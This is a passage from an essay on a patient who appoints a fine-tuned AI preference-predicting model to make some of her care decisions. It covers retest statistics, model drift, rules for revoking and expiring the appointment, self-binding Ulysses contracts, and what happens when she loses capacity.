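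Allen and colleagues point out that doctors also influence patients by how they present the options, and that a hospital can audit a model's wording more easily than a doctor's. They caution that if a patient chose differently with a model than without it, that wouldn't prove harmful steering, since good help changes choices too. They suggest checking whether a patient's decision stays the same when she reconsiders it, and whether she can explain it in terms of her own values. The organist could take the question home and answer it again two weeks later without the model. Giving the same answer would be reassuring, though people can get used to a preference that somebody talked them into.

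### When agreement falls from 18 to 13

In January, the model matched 18 of the organist's 20 answers (90%). A year later, it matches 13 of 20 on new questions (65%). Both tests are small, so the drop may be due to chance. The model's true accuracy could plausibly have been anywhere from 70% to 97% in January, and it could be anywhere from 43% to 82% now. Perhaps it was about 78% all along.

To see how often chance alone would produce a gap this large, we can shuffle all 40 results, 31 matches and 9 mismatches, and deal them into two groups of 20. The matches split at least as unevenly as 18 and 13 about 13% of the time. The true change in the match rate could plausibly be anything from a rise of about 1 percentage point to a fall of 48. If she had answered 40 questions each time, with 36 matches and then 26, chance would produce such a gap less than 2% of the time.

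The model's score is likely to fall somewhat even if the organist's preferences haven't changed. If the organist tried five models and appointed the one with the best score, luck probably contributed to that score. The new questions may also involve closer choices, which are harder to predict.

The developer can learn more by comparing the current model's answers with the January copy's than from the total score. If the two answer even one question differently with any randomness switched off, the model has changed, but one question can't show whether the change made it worse. Suppose they disagree on four of the new questions and the January copy is right on all four, so that it would have scored 17. If both versions were equally good, the January copy would still be right on all four about one time in 16.

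The mismatches may also share a subject. Perhaps 8 of the 20 new questions were about the organist's hands, and 6 of the 7 mismatches were among those 8, with her choosing a longer life each time. If mismatches were random, at least 6 of the 7 would be about her hands less than 1% of the time. However, anyone who looks for a pattern in seven mismatches has a good chance of finding one, so the developer should test the idea with ten more questions about her hands, and should also ask her directly. If she says that playing has mattered less to her since the arthritis began, that explains the mismatches better than another hundred questions would.

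She can limit the model's power without waiting for proof. She could decide in advance that if it scores below 15 out of 20 on a retest, it may only advise her until she has tested it further. A model that is right 90% of the time would score that low in only about 1% of retests, while one whose accuracy had fallen to 65% would do so about three times in four.

### Updating, expiry and revocation

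Earp and colleagues think a P4 could be more current than an advance directive, because its data could include the patient's last weeks or months. But if a competent person uses her model every day, her latest emails may repeat what it told her. The organist excluded everything written since her diagnosis, so the developer can't add newer material unless she changes her instruction.

The published proposals concern patients who can no longer revoke anything, so a competent person needs further rules. The organist and her hospital could agree on these:

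1. The hospital uses only the version she tested. If the provider changes or withdraws it, the replacement may only advise her until it passes a new test.
2. The developer retests the model every six months, and sooner after a bereavement, a new diagnosis or any other event she names.
3. She goes through the mismatches with someone who has no stake in the model's score. For each one, she says whether she has changed, the model was wrong or she was having a bad day.
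4. The developer updates the model only with material she has approved, and leaves out anything she wrote about a subject after seeing the model's predictions on it.
5. The appointment expires after a year for groceries and hospital visits, and after three months for treatments. If she doesn't renew it, those decisions return to her.
6. She can revoke the appointment at any time by telling any member of staff, without giving a reason. Staff then cancel every choice that they have not yet carried out.

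The appointment shouldn't renew automatically, because she may have forgotten about it. Revoking it can't reverse an operation. A developer also can't simply remove her letters from a fine-tuned model, so she should be able to have the whole model deleted.

### Someone who asked to be held to her earlier values

Someone who appoints a model to protect her from her own panic, but can revoke the appointment at any time, could revoke it while panicking. The organist might try to prevent this by adding a line to her instruction: "If I get frightened and ask for A, give me B anyway."

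Psychiatry has a similar arrangement, called a self-binding directive or Ulysses contract, in which a person with bipolar disorder, for example, can consent in advance to treatment that she expects to refuse during an episode. The second name comes from Homer's Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas for release while he listened to the Sirens. Dutch law has provided for such directives since 2008, according to *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues, 2023). *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* explains that, unlike with ordinary directives, the person cannot revoke them in the circumstances for which she wrote them.

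These directives are easiest to defend when the illness has taken away the person's capacity. The main concern identified in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* is how to be sure that capacity has been lost. The organist's request resembles the more controversial contracts in *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder*, which would usually bind a patient who is most likely still legally competent.

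One good reason to hold her to the line she wrote is that she wrote it calmly, with exactly this situation in mind. If her latest wish always overrides her earlier ones, she can never protect her plans from a bad hour that she saw coming. Her doctor would be following her hasty decision over her considered one.

But the woman asking for A may know things she didn't know when she wrote the line, such as what it is like to be this ill, and she is the one who will live with the result. Also, if she refuses B, her doctors can't give it to her without force. If they follow the earlier instruction and withhold A, and she keeps refusing B, she gets no treatment at all, an outcome she never wanted.

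Her present choice should therefore prevail as long as she has capacity. But she can decide in advance what must happen before her doctors act on it. She could ask them to wait three days, give her the letter she wrote in January and let her talk to the choirmaster. If she still wants A after that, they give her A. They should shorten the wait if she would otherwise lose the chance to have a treatment. Stronger commitments are easier to defend when enforcing them doesn't require touching her body or withholding care, as with a savings account that requires 30 days' notice for withdrawals.

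If a retest suggests that the model persuaded her to want A, her doctor should tell her so and ask again. If she still wants A, her decision counts as much as it would if a friend had persuaded her.

### When she loses capacity

If the organist still has capacity and now prefers A, she has changed her mind. She has lost capacity for this decision if, for example, a high fever keeps her from remembering the options long enough to compare them. Disagreeing with the model is not a sign of incapacity, so the doctor who assesses her shouldn't know which option the model selected. Otherwise, the hospital might start to question her competence whenever she disagrees with the model.

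Once she loses capacity, she can no longer use her veto or revoke the appointment, so the model should not keep its powers unchanged. If she will probably recover soon and the decision can wait, her doctors should wait. Otherwise, her agreement to accept either A or B may still count as an advance decision, because she understood both treatments when she gave it. Its legal force depends on where she lives.

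For decisions that she never considered, the appointment should end. The model's prediction then becomes evidence for a human surrogate, as with the P4.

The developer should stop updating the model at that point, since its purpose is now to estimate what she valued when she could last decide for herself. Earp and colleagues would still ask an incapacitated patient what she wants, as far as she can say, because her answer may indicate her earlier preferences or deserve weight in itself. If the organist recovers, her doctors should ask whether she still wants the appointment before it restarts, and the developer should test the model again, because the illness may have changed what she cares about.
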